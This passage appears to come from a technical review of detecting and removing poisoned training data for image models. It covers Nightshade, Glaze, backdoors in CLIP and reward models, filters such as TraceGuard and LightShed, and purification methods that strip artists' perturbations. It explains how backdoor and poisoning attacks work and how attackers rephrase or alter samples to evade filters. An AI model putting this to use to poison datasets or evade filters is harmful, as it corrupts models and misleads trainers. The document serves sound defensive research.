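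The inner product $\langle a,b\rangle$ is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The average of 300 gradients of equal length is as long as each of them if they all point the same way, but only about 6% as long if they are all at right angles to one another. An attacker therefore needs samples that the model represents similarly and that push its output towards the same target. The trainer can't calculate in advance how closely the poisoned samples' gradients align, because she doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so practical filters look for indirect signs.

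### Local density in CLIP training data

Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for groups of poisoned samples in the features that a trained model computes. Many early methods were designed for classifiers and need class labels, which captioned image datasets don't have.

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) use outlier detection, a much older statistical technique. They first train a CLIP model on the suspect dataset. If the dataset contains a backdoor, the model learns to place images with the trigger close together and far from everything else. They then draw random batches of 2,048 image-text pairs and measure how far each image is from its 16th nearest neighbour in the batch. If one sample in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned image is the only poisoned one in its batch about four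 times in five, so all its neighbours are clean and far away.

One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the image's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a higher score means the image is more isolated.

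Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on the 2.3 million pairs of CC3M that were still online. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a poisoned sample scores higher than a clean one. The AUC was between 97% and almost 100% with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and between 71% and 99% with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The lowest value was for a clean-label backdoor that worked only 19% of the time. They also used a closely related score to remove the most suspicious 10% of the data, then trained again. The success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, and accuracy on clean images dropped by about one percentage point at most.

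The detector also found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same odd caption. When Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from these pictures and added it to other images, a public CLIP model trained on the larger CC12M dataset matched 99% of those images to the cake caption.

Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but first training the CLIP model took about 100 GPU-hours, and about 400 for CC12M. If compute grows in proportion to the data, a dataset of MONET's size would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 GPU-hours, or 2% to 3% of the compute used to build MONET. The CLIP embeddings that come with MONET probably can't replace this training, because the model that produced them wasn't trained on MONET and so may not have learned the triggers in it.

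Li and colleagues got much worse results from the same detector. Across 19 attacks, it caught an average of 7.4% of the poisoned samples, and only 4.8% for a simple patch backdoor, which Huang and colleagues had detected almost perfectly. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their dataset for that attack had 100,000 pairs, and a CLIP model trained on so few may organise images too poorly for poisoned ones to stand out.

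### TraceGuard's six features

TraceGuard doesn't train a model on the suspect data. It uses a finished CLIP model to turn every image and caption into a vector, then computes six features for each sample:

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour Support, image to text | How similar a caption is to the captions of the most similar images | Low |
| Neighbour Support, text to image | How similar an image is to the images with the most similar captions | Low |
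| Neighbour Disagreement | Whether moving to similar images and then to similar captions leads to different samples than the reverse order | High |
| Image-Text Support Gap | How much similarity to the neighbours drops between images and captions | High |
| Text-Span Frequency | How common the sample's most frequent short phrase is in the dataset | High |
| Text-Span Erasure Gain | How much image-to-text support rises after deleting one phrase from the caption | High |

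Neighbour Support is the easiest to work through. Write $e(y_i)$ for the vector of sample $i$'s caption, scaled to length 1, and $N(i)$ for the $k$ samples whose images are most similar to image $i$. Then

$$S_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)} \langle e(y_i), e(y_j)\rangle$$

Suppose $k$ is 3 and a photograph of a dog has the caption "a banana on a plate". Its three nearest images also show dogs, and their captions mention dogs. The banana caption's similarities to those three captions might be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, giving a support of 0.2. If the caption were "a dog asleep on a red sofa", the similarities might be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, giving a support of 0.8. TraceGuard uses ten neighbours.

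No single feature works for every attack. Neighbour Disagreement alone caught 90% of the poisoned samples, with a 5% false positive rate, from Shadowcast, an attack that teaches a model to mistake one concept for another. The best single feature caught only 28% of those from a backdoor called BadCLIP.

### From rankings to a removal threshold

TraceGuard ranks the samples by each feature and combines the results into five rankings. For example, one combines both directions of Neighbour Support, and another uses each sample's most suspicious position on any feature. It then counts how many of the five rankings have a given sample in the top 10%. A poisoned sample should rank highly in several of them more often than an unusual but harmless picture, which may rank highly in one.

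TraceGuard next picks the ranking whose top samples have the highest counts and decides how far down to cut. It tries fixed fractions $p$ of the dataset, from 1% to 70%. For each one it calculates the contrast $c(p)$, the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among the fractions with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the largest value of

$$p\,\big(c(p) - 2\big)$$

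If the contrast is 3.3 for the top 5% and 2.4 for the top 10%, the values are 0.065 and 0.04, so TraceGuard flags the top 5%, which has the higher value. The trainer doesn't have to guess how many samples are poisoned. But if no fraction qualifies, TraceGuard flags the top 1%, so it flags some samples in every dataset, even a clean one.

It then checks whether a different set fits better. If an otherwise rare phrase is common among the suspicious samples, it considers every sample that contains the phrase, including those below the cut. If no phrase links them, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking followed by a sharp drop in the feature's value. It then chooses the set with the highest contrast. On MP-Nav, another attack that swaps concepts, this step raised recall from 5% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

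### Results on 19 attacks

On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter, which uses a vision-language model to check whether picture and text agree, removed 46.9% of the poisoned samples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. Some of these tests were small. For the patch backdoor, most of the reported changes are multiples of 12.5 percentage points, which suggests the test used only about eight images.

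Li and colleagues give figures for five of the other six:

| Attack | Poison removed | Success before filtering | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions | 91.3% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| TokenSwap, a backdoor in captioning models | 92.1% | 82.5% | 39.2% |
| CBV, a clean-label backdoor | 90.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| BadCLIP++, a backdoor in CLIP | 100% | 91.4% | 3.2% |
| CorruptEncoder, a backdoor in image encoders | 100% | 0.02% | 1.7% |

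CBV and CorruptEncoder hardly worked even without filtering, so their results are weak evidence about the filter. TraceGuard did fail against ToxicTextCLIP. In a follow-up, removing every poisoned sample cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 1.6%, while removing only the ones TraceGuard had found left it at 79%. The 9% it missed were enough for the attack to work, much as 24 leftover Nightshade images might still be enough to spoil a model's images of dogs. TokenSwap is harder to judge, because its success rate after filtering was only 6.3% in a second experiment.

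#### Poison rates, encoders and mixtures

If TraceGuard did as well on the running example as it did on average, it would remove 295 of the company's 300 Nightshade images and about 5,400 clean ones. Only about 5% of the removed images would be poisoned, but the five poisoned images left would probably do little harm. TraceGuard took between half an hour and an hour to process 100,000 samples on hardware with H100 GPUs. Extrapolating from the largest dataset tested, which had about 592,000 samples, suggests that MONET would take two to four weeks.

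The average looks fragile because TraceGuard did much worse in other tests. In the main experiment, it found all the BadCLIP++ samples, which made up about 0.3% of the data, judging by the removal figures. This is the same share as in the running example. But when Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison, TraceGuard found none of it at any of the four rates they tested below 5%, although it discarded 10% of the data each time. Replacing the CLIP model with a closely related version cut BadCLIP++ recall from 100% to 1%. When two attacks were mixed, TraceGuard caught all of the BadCLIP++ samples but fewer than 5% of the patch backdoor's, probably because it selects a single final set.

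An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can sometimes evade it. Li and colleagues tested this by altering the images, the wording or both in three attacks. Rewording alone didn't hide BadCLIP++ or MP-Nav. Changing both the images and the wording in BadCLIP++ cut TraceGuard's recall to 1% in one version, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 87% to 8%. The Text-Guided Backdoor combines an ordinary trigger word with small changes to the image. Using just two alternative wordings lowered TraceGuard's recall on this attack from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack before filtering. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

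#### Clean data that the filter removes

TraceGuard always flags something, so it removes data even from a dataset with no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of three clean datasets that each came from one source, and 20% of a clean mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the CC3M images but only 6% of those from one part of COCO, a set of photographs with captions written for the dataset. MONET is also a mixture, so a trainer who used TraceGuard on it would need to check which sources were losing the most. Li and colleagues warn that a removal doesn't prove that a contributor meant harm. An illustrator with an unusual style could have her pictures removed even if she had never used Nightshade.

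### Would these filters find Nightshade?

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested Nightshade or trained a diffusion model, so their filters are unproven against Nightshade. The most encouraging evidence is that TraceGuard caught all the poison from Shadowcast and MP-Nav, two attacks that, like Nightshade, keep each image-caption pair plausible while teaching a model to confuse two concepts. But the models poisoned in those tests answer questions about images rather than generate them. The result also depended heavily on the encoder. With two other CLIP models, recall on Shadowcast fell to 2% and 3%. With a third, TraceGuard caught all the poison but also discarded half of the clean data.

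The encoder is likely to be the main obstacle with Nightshade too. TraceGuard encodes images with CLIP, which probably still places the illustrator's picture of a sleeping dog near other pictures of dogs. If so, its neighbours have captions about dogs, and its Neighbour Support is as high as that of a clean picture.

Using the generator's encoder $E$ instead of CLIP for the images might help. The 300 dog pictures should then lie near pictures of cats, whose captions don't mention dogs, so their support should fall. However, the features from $E$ also reflect layout, colour and texture, so the nearest neighbours of a brown dog on a red sofa may be other brown things on red furniture. If clean images also have poor support, it won't distinguish the poisoned ones.

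The phrase-matching step could also help the trainer. In the running example, only about 400 of 100,000 captions contain "dog", and 300 of those are poisoned. If enough of the 300 reached the initial suspicious set, TraceGuard might pick out "dog" as a phrase that is common there and rare elsewhere, then flag all 400. This would stop the attack but also remove about 100 clean pictures. But if artists each chose their own concept to attack, the dataset would contain many small attacks, and TraceGuard might catch only one of them.

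The local-density detector may struggle with Nightshade for a different reason. In the attacks that Huang and colleagues studied, learning the trigger usually helps CLIP match images to captions, because the trigger predicts the caption. Learning Nightshade's perturbation would help little, because a picture of a dog already predicts the word "dog". The closest comparison is their clean-label test, on which the ResNet-50 version did well, with an AUC of 97%. But that attack put the same visible patch on every image, whereas Nightshade computes a new perturbation for each one.

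A trainer could test TraceGuard on Nightshade by adding 300 Nightshade images to 100,000 clean ones and running the filter twice, once with CLIP and once with the encoder of the model she plans to train. The test would be inexpensive, and making the images would take longer than the filtering.

### Poison in preference data

Many recent image models go through a final stage of training on human preferences. Annotators choose the better of two images for the same prompt, and the generator learns to produce more images like the ones they chose. Often a separate reward model first learns to predict these choices and then scores the generator's output.

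*The Alignment Illusion* introduces an attack on this stage called BadReward. To make a model draw strawberries whenever a user asks for fruit, the attacker submits a good picture of some other fruit together with a poor one. The attacker perturbs the good picture so that the reward model's image encoder, often CLIP, maps it close to a strawberry. Annotators choose it because it is the better picture, and the reward model learns to reward strawberry features. The experiments poisoned 2% of the data, or about 900 of 44,900 pairs. The reward model ranked strawberries higher in 55.5% of test comparisons before the attack and in all of them afterwards.

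BadReward should be easier to find than Nightshade in one respect, because it often targets CLIP itself and a filter that uses CLIP can detect the shift. But the mismatch between image and prompt can be very slight. For example, a prompt about fruit still fits an image that CLIP places among strawberries. The pipeline's ordinary filters don't help much either, because they check for qualities such as clear preferences and good text, which the poisoned pairs have.

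A detector with an AUC of 80% could still leave most of this poison in place. If clean and poisoned scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 13% of the poison at a 1% false positive rate. That would remove about 115 of the 900 pairs, leaving 1.7% of the data poisoned. In a version of the attack where the attacker also set the labels, the shift in the reward model's scores had already reached its peak when 1.5% of the data was poisoned.

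### Strength against detectability

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found that adding more poisoned samples to an image classifier's training data makes a backdoor harder to remove from the finished model, but also makes it easier to tell that the model has one. They argue that researchers who test these two properties separately make attacks look more dangerous than they are, because a real attacker needs a backdoor that is both hard to detect and hard to remove.

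Li and colleagues found that stronger attacks can be easier to detect in training data, as others have found for poisoned models. They made weak, intermediate and full-strength versions of five attacks, keeping the share of poisoned samples the same. TraceGuard's features moved further from their clean values as the attacks got stronger. The CLIP alignment score barely changed, and it caught at most 13% of the full-strength poison at a 5% false positive rate. So the trade-off between strength and stealth depends on whether the filter measures something that the attack needs. The reworded Text-Guided Backdoor also shows that an attacker can sometimes make an attack harder to detect without weakening it.

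More poison can make detection harder for some methods. The local-density method relies on poisoned samples being rare enough to look isolated in a batch. At 10% poison, they start to appear among each other's nearest neighbours, and Huang and colleagues had to compare each image with 256 neighbours instead of 16 to keep the method working well.

The trade-off also matters less to artists than to saboteurs. A saboteur fails if the trainer finds and deletes her samples. But an illustrator who uses Nightshade to keep companies from training on her work succeeds if a filter removes her painting, so she has little reason to weaken the perturbation to avoid detection. That changes if the trainer removes the perturbation and trains on the painting anyway.

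## Detecting the perturbation in a single image

A trainer who wants to keep a protected painting but remove its perturbation first has to find the perturbation. A detector can look for it in the pixels alone, without comparing the image with its caption or with other samples, so a Nightshade image's matching caption doesn't help it evade this kind of detection.

### Why a public tool gives its detector away

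Glaze and Nightshade are free to download, so a trainer can run them as easily as an artist can. Suppose she takes 10,000 photographs that she knows are clean and puts each one through Nightshade. Subtracting each original from its treated copy gives her 10,000 exact perturbations. She can then train a network $D$ to output the perturbation $\delta$ when it receives a treated image and a blank image when it receives a clean one. In the simplest version, training minimises

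$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert D(x+\delta)-\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert D(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

At 94 seconds per image, one desktop graphics card would make the treated copies in about 11 days, and eight cards would take less than a day and a half.

The developers can't prevent this by keeping the tool secret, because then artists couldn't use it. But a saboteur can write her own code and never release it, which leaves the trainer with no pairs to learn from. This approach is therefore much better suited to finding images from protesting artists than from a careful saboteur.

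Shawn Shan, one of Nightshade's developers, said in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) that the team had designed the tool to make bad data very hard to separate from good.

### LightShed

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the publicly available tools to build *LightShed*, an autoencoder that detects and removes perturbations. As Martin and colleagues describe it, the encoder suppresses the picture's content and the decoder reconstructs only the perturbation. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, by contrast, rebuilds the picture. LightShed's output is an image $\hat\delta$ that estimates the perturbation and should be nearly blank if the input was clean.

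LightShed then has to decide whether $\hat\delta$ is blank enough. It uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied a set of values is. For an image whose pixel values $v$ each occur with frequency $q_v$, the usual formula is

$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_v q_v \log_2 q_v$$

The entropy is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 1 if half the pixels have one value and half have another. LightShed flags an image when the entropy exceeds about 0.07. This threshold is so low that an output with only two pixel values would exceed it once about 0.8% of the pixels differed from the background.

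LightShed's design also assumes that perturbations have lower entropy than the pictures they are hidden in. They are regular enough for a network to learn to reconstruct them, but still more varied than a blank output.

If LightShed flags an image, it subtracts the estimate. For a treated image $x+\delta$, the result is

$$x_{\text{clean}} = (x+\delta)-\hat\delta = x + (\delta-\hat\delta)$$

Subtracting the estimated perturbation $\hat\delta$ from the image restores the original painting if the estimate is perfect. Otherwise the error $\delta-\hat\delta$ stays in the image, and even a small error may disturb the generator's encoder.

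#### Detection rates and cleaned images

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and passed 100% of clean ones. The first figure implies that the test included at least 4,000 poisoned images, since even one miss in a smaller set would round to 99.97% or lower.

They also report that LightShed works against Glaze and generalises across perturbation techniques, so one model can recognise several kinds. The LightShed project page describes the detection step as a check for known poisoning techniques, so this is not quite a claim that it can find any perturbation. The page offers the code only on request and only for research, so a company would probably have to build its own version.

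According to the University of Cambridge, removing the perturbation makes an image usable for training again, but detection rates can't confirm this. The direct test is to train three copies of a model, one on the originals, one on the Nightshade versions and one on the cleaned versions, and compare how well they draw the target concept. If LightShed's subtraction works, the third model should do about as well as the first. Martin and colleagues ran their own tests of LightShed's detection and reconstruction but didn't train an image generator on its output.

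Before paying for a training run, a trainer can do a cheaper check by adding cleaned copies to the encoder test described earlier. If the cleaned latents aren't much closer to the originals than the treated ones are, there is little point in the training run.

### What makes the perturbations recognisable

Glaze and Nightshade compute a new perturbation for every image, yet a network can still recognise them. Part of the reason is probably that each tool repeats the same kind of optimisation against the same kind of encoder, so it should keep producing patterns that this encoder responds to.

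Martin and colleagues looked for such regularities in nine artworks. They made three altered versions of each, one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They then ran all 36 images, including the originals, through LightShed without retraining it. When they mapped LightShed's internal features, the four versions of each artwork were close together. Within these groups, the clean and Nightshade versions occupied separate areas, while the Glaze version overlapped with the one treated with both tools. The tool applied last seemed to determine an image's position.

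Treated images produced the strongest responses in the second and third layers of LightShed's encoder, while the fourth and fifth hardly responded. Early layers of an image network usually respond to edges and textures and later ones to objects, so LightShed seems to recognise a kind of texture. A small set of channels in those layers responded to the perturbation across different pictures and styles.

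Martin and colleagues used a second set of 42 illustrations and 3D renderings to study how the perturbations relate to the pictures. They broke each image down into wave patterns that differ in direction and fineness, as a perceptual hash does. A picture of a cube, for example, has most of its energy in the directions of its edges and shading. They found that Glaze and Nightshade mainly change the energy along those same directions, whereas random noise would change it in all directions. This helps to hide the perturbation from people, but it also means that a network that has learned how the perturbation follows edges and shading can roughly predict it from the picture.

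Their other evidence for a link with image content is weaker. They blacked out one small window of the clean image at a time and measured the average difference from the treated image. Inside a black window, that difference is the brightness of the treated image. The maps therefore mostly show where the picture is bright, and would look much the same with almost any faint perturbation. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that lighting dominates the maps for smooth objects.

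#### Two tools in sequence, and faint perturbations

Martin and colleagues report that LightShed detected 93.8% of Nightshade images, 50.0% of Glaze images and 100% of images treated with both. They present these as rates for protected artworks, but their own numbers show otherwise. The same table breaks down 288 synthetic tests by type of noise, by mask (the pattern that sets where the noise is strong or weak) and by the mask's brightness. Converted to counts, each of the three breakdowns adds up to 174 detections. The rates for Glaze and Nightshade must therefore come from these 288 tests, in which the researchers took noise, including noise derived from the tools, weakened it with a mask and added it to a clean image. There were 48 tests for each type of noise:

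| Noise added to the clean image | Detected, out of 48 | Average entropy of LightShed's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 48 | 2.46 |
| Nightshade | 45 | 1.27 |
| Random noise | 37 | 2.42 |
| Glaze | 24 | 0.91 |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 20 | 0.16 |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0 | 0.002 |

The masks changed the perturbations, so these figures don't directly contradict the 99.98% that Foerster and colleagues report for whole Nightshade images. The Glaze figure is also uncertain. The text of the same paper lists Glaze noise among the highest-entropy types, at about 2.4, and reports that LightShed detected it in nearly all cases.

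Using Nightshade and Glaze together, in the order the University of Chicago recommended, seems to make detection easier. The average entropy for the combination is higher than the averages for the two tools added together. For an artist who already uses Nightshade, adding Glaze increases the risk of detection only slightly, since LightShed finds nearly all Nightshade images anyway. Adding Nightshade may increase the risk more for an artist who uses only Glaze.

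The faintest noise was the hardest to detect. With the darkest masks, which let the least noise through, LightShed detected 11 of 36 composites. It detected 26 with medium masks and 24 with the brightest. Martin and colleagues suggest that detection dipped with the brightest masks because very strong noise begins to look like legitimate artistic texture. An artist could evade LightShed by using a weaker perturbation, but that would probably also have less effect on the model.

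### The running example at the reported rates

The company has 300 Nightshade images among 100,000. At a detection rate of 99.98%, LightShed would miss 0.06 of them on average, so it would most likely find all 300. With no false positives, it would flag no clean images. The earlier alignment filter caught 141 of the 300 and discarded 9,970 clean images.

The result depends on recall staying very high. At the 93.8% recall measured in the masked tests, about 19 poisoned images would remain, which could still spoil some pictures of dogs. At 50% recall, 150 would remain, more than enough for the attack to work.

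The company should also check how it prepares the images. Resizing and recompression change the perturbation, so a detector trained only on files straight from the tool may do worse on files from the web. Martin and colleagues write that LightShed can handle moderate processing of this kind. A company that builds its own detector can apply the same resizing and compression to its training pairs as to its scraped images.

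### A perfect score and billions of images

A 100% score on clean images doesn't mean that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $f$, the probability of no false alarms among $n$ randomly chosen clean images is $(1-f)^n$. A perfect score therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. At the limit,

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

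This is called the rule of three. It gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. The next table applies it to the clean images in the running example, to the final version of MONET and to the 2.9 billion pairs with which MONET's builders started, assuming that nearly all of the images are clean:

| Clean test images, no false alarms | Highest plausible rate | False alarms among 99,700 | Among 103.8 million | Among 2.9 billion |
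|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 299 | 311,000 | 8.7 million |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 | 62,000 | 1.7 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 | 3,100 | 87,000 |

Suppose LightShed flagged none of 5,000 clean images in a test. In the running example, the company could still expect at most about 60 false alarms, so at least 83% of the flagged images would be poisoned. That is far better than any of the earlier filters. But if a dataset of MONET's size contained 1,000 Nightshade images, there could be 62,000 false alarms, and precision could be as low as 1.6%. To be confident of fewer than 100 false alarms among 2.9 billion images, a tester would need to run LightShed on 87 million clean images without a single false alarm.

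Even in the bad case, a trainer who deletes every image the detector flags loses at most 0.06% of her clean images. False positives matter more if she wants to contact the artists, count how common Nightshade is, or subtract the perturbation, because a clean image has no perturbation to subtract.

The rule of three also assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images the trainer will scan, which is probably the bigger problem. The web contains scanned prints, film grain, screenshots, heavy compression and thickly textured paintings, and a detector may make mistakes on a whole category of images that the test set barely covered. In the masked tests, LightShed flagged plain random noise in 37 of 48 cases, although such noise poisons nothing. Even if the paper's table swapped the rows for plain noise and Glaze, which would fit the text better, the count would still be 24. Real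 film grain differs from computer-generated noise, but it would be sensible to test the detector on some before scanning a photo archive.

An auditor could inexpensively measure false alarms on real web images by using files that predate the public release of Glaze and Nightshade. If a file still matches a cryptographic hash recorded before March 2023, it is older than both tools, and any detection is almost certainly a false alarm. The auditor could run the detector on ten million such files and break down the errors by website, file format and style. If it flagged 600 of them, the false positive rate would be about 0.006%, with a small margin of error. Newer web images may differ from older ones, for example in how websites compress them, so the auditor should also test a smaller set of recent images whose history she knows.

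The release date also reduces the number of images to check. Only about 19 million of MONET's images come from neither the older web lists nor AI generators. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, checking only those would produce about 11,400 false alarms instead of 62,000. This narrower check would miss treated images that someone had since placed at an old web address, unless the trainer also checked the hashes.

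### Replies from the developers, and new versions

An earlier attack adds noise to a protected image and then upscales it, which requires no examples of the tool's output. In a note on the attack, the University of Chicago team says that Glaze 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies widely between styles and artists. The team first tested its own implementation of the attack. After the attackers shared their code, the team added those results and acknowledged that the attackers' code produced better images.

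Updating the tool is less effective against a detector that learns from examples, because the new version is also public. For example, *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results for a Glaze-removal program trained on images from version 2.1, the update meant to resist the upscaling attack.

If a new version of Nightshade came out, a trainer would have to apply it to a fresh set of clean images, retrain her detector and measure its false alarms again. Until then, she wouldn't know how many images treated with the new version it missed. She would also have to keep detecting the old version, because pictures that artists had already posted would still carry the old perturbation. This would perhaps take a company a few weeks. To switch to the new version, an artist would have to treat her whole portfolio again and replace every file. The trainer can also collect images now and wait for a better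 detector before training on them.

A new version of Nightshade could use perturbations that are harder for a detector to learn. Martin and colleagues suggest making them less predictable, varying them across the picture and adapting them to its frequencies. In their tests, LightShed never detected random noise enlarged fourfold, so an unfamiliar pattern can escape it. But Nightshade's perturbation is more constrained than that noise, because it has to move a dog's features towards a cat's and stay nearly invisible. The developers could also add a penalty to Nightshade's objective whenever a copy of the detector responds. That would probably work against that copy, but the trainer would then train another detector on the new images.

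The LightShed researchers say they want better protection for artists, and one of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, told the University of Cambridge that they see the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses". In the meantime, artists have few good alternatives to Glaze and Nightshade. They can put their work behind a paywall or a log-in page, but Scientific American notes that this limits their audience. Zakuga, an artist who uses both tools, told the magazine that the tools are "the best solution we have now".

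Glaze and Nightshade have changed little since the upscaling attack. The Glaze home page now offers version 2.2, described there as adding support for newer graphics cards. The latest Nightshade version on the University of Chicago download page is 1.0.2, a bug fix for Mac computers from April 2024. A detector trained on that version would probably still recognise most Nightshade images artists post today.

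## Cleaning or discarding a flagged image

Once a detector flags an image, the trainer can delete it or try to remove the perturbation, which researchers call purification, and train on the cleaned image. Purification doesn't require a detector, because a trainer could purify every image. Most methods also work without knowing which tool the artist used.

Purification mildly processes an image to disrupt the perturbation. A dog still looks like a dog after almost any mild processing, but the perturbation is finely fitted to a particular encoder, and changing the pixels can spoil that fit. Purification can also damage fine brushwork, which likewise consists of small differences between pixels.

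### Ways to weaken a perturbation

JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns and stores the finest ones only roughly. Blurring has a similar effect because it averages neighbouring pixels. Many perturbations have much of their energy in fine patterns, as Martin and colleagues note, so both treatments weaken them. But the treatments also damage the artwork, and a model trained on damaged pictures learns to produce them. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues let the mimic repair the results with a denoiser or an upscaler, a program that enlarges a picture and fills in missing detail. Artists still judged the protection successful in more than 85% of ratings.

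Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, made this recipe far more effective by replacing compression with random noise, because upscaling magnified the marks that compression left. They used Stable Diffusion's upscaler, which was trained on images with added noise and so can remove noise of a known strength while it redraws the detail. Noise alone leaves the perturbation in place, and upscaling alone roughly preserves it, but the combination, which they call noisy upscaling, left no noise or perturbation that they could see.

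DiffPure applies a similar idea with a complete diffusion model. It first mixes noise $\epsilon$ into the protected image $x$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

A larger $t$ means a smaller $\alpha_t$ and more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The right amount of noise masks the faint perturbation but leaves the large shapes, and the model fills in detail typical of ordinary images. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much causes the model to add detail that wasn't in the artist's original.

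*IMPRESS* (2023) describes a method that uses a side effect of the perturbation. If an autoencoder encodes an ordinary image and decodes it again, the picture comes back almost unchanged. A protected image comes back visibly altered, because the perturbation has shifted its latent. The program therefore searches for an image $x'$ that stays close to the protected one but survives the round trip, by reducing

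$$\lVert x' - D(E(x'))\rVert^2$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder.

The newest approach uses general image-editing models instead of a special program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected images to four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, with prompts such as "Denoise the image". On the open models, a strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise the model adds before it rebuilds the picture, with the same trade-off as in DiffPure.

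Zhao and colleagues built EditorClean by fine-tuning one such model, FLUX.1-fill-dev, on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with added noise, so that it learned to reproduce each picture without the noise. They attribute its success largely to model mismatch. A purifier that uses the encoder the perturbation targets starts from a distorted latent, while a model with a different design may be barely affected by the perturbation. EditorClean also uses a much larger model than the older purifiers do, so comparing them doesn't show how much the mismatch contributes.

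### Whether style copying comes back

Hönig and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether a mimic can copy a style from cleaned images. They took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and protected them with Glaze 1.1.1, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, a tool designed to prevent fake personalised images. They then cleaned the pictures, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and generated images from ten prompts per artist.

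Online workers compared each result with an image from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. They judged quality and style separately, with five workers per comparison. A score of 50% means that they preferred the two equally often, so that protection made no difference. The table gives the quality score first, then the style score:

| Cleaning method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
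|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% | 12% / 22% |
| Added noise | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% | 21% / 31% |
| DiffPure | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% | 27% / 31% |
| IMPRESS++, an extended IMPRESS | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% | 32% / 29% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% | 45% / 44% |

Noisy upscaling removed a little over half of Glaze's remaining effect. It worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). Results varied much more between individual artists, with quality scores for Glaze after noisy upscaling ranging from 12% to 56%. The model also copied the lowest-scoring artist's style badly when trained on unprotected work.

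Even without cleaning, Glaze was much weaker than its original evaluation suggested. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the Glaze paper's ratings imply a score of at most 10%, although its raters answered a different question. They think the discrepancy probably comes from the fine-tuning script, which an artist can't control when someone mimics their work. The Glaze team's script used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper stated version 2.1, and it also produced worse imitations of unprotected art.

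The claim that cleaning makes imitations indistinguishable from those of unprotected work is less secure. It relies on scores of 51% to 62%, which come from choosing, for each prompt, whichever of the four cleaning methods the workers rated best. But the comparison used only one image from unprotected work per prompt. If all four methods were as good as that baseline and the workers voted at random, choosing the best of the four would score about 72%. It is safer to conclude that one simple method makes copying nearly as successful as it would have been without protection.

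The workers also weren't artists. Most artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in these tools. The researchers argue that ordinary viewers are the people who might buy an imitation, which is reasonable if the worry is lost sales.

#### Replies from the tool developers

The Glaze team disputed the results for IMPRESS in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They ran its code and found that the method had little effect except for well-known historical artists whose work the base model had already learned. They also criticised its metrics and found that applying it to clean images made imitations worse.

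Later tests partly support them. In the table above, the extended IMPRESS improved the quality of imitations from Glaze images but slightly lowered their style score compared with no cleaning. Zhao and colleagues tested the original method on six other protections. For five of them, edited pictures were slightly further from the desired result with IMPRESS than without cleaning. But IMPRESS did less harm to edits of clean images than EditorClean did, so it is not the only method that damages clean pictures.

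The Glaze team responded to noisy upscaling with Glaze 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues acknowledge protects against the specific attacks they describe. They had also tested version 2.0, which its developers said would better protect smooth art such as cartoons, on one artist who draws in that style. Noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect copying, although they judged this only by eye. Pictures that artists treated with those earlier versions remain vulnerable wherever copies survive.

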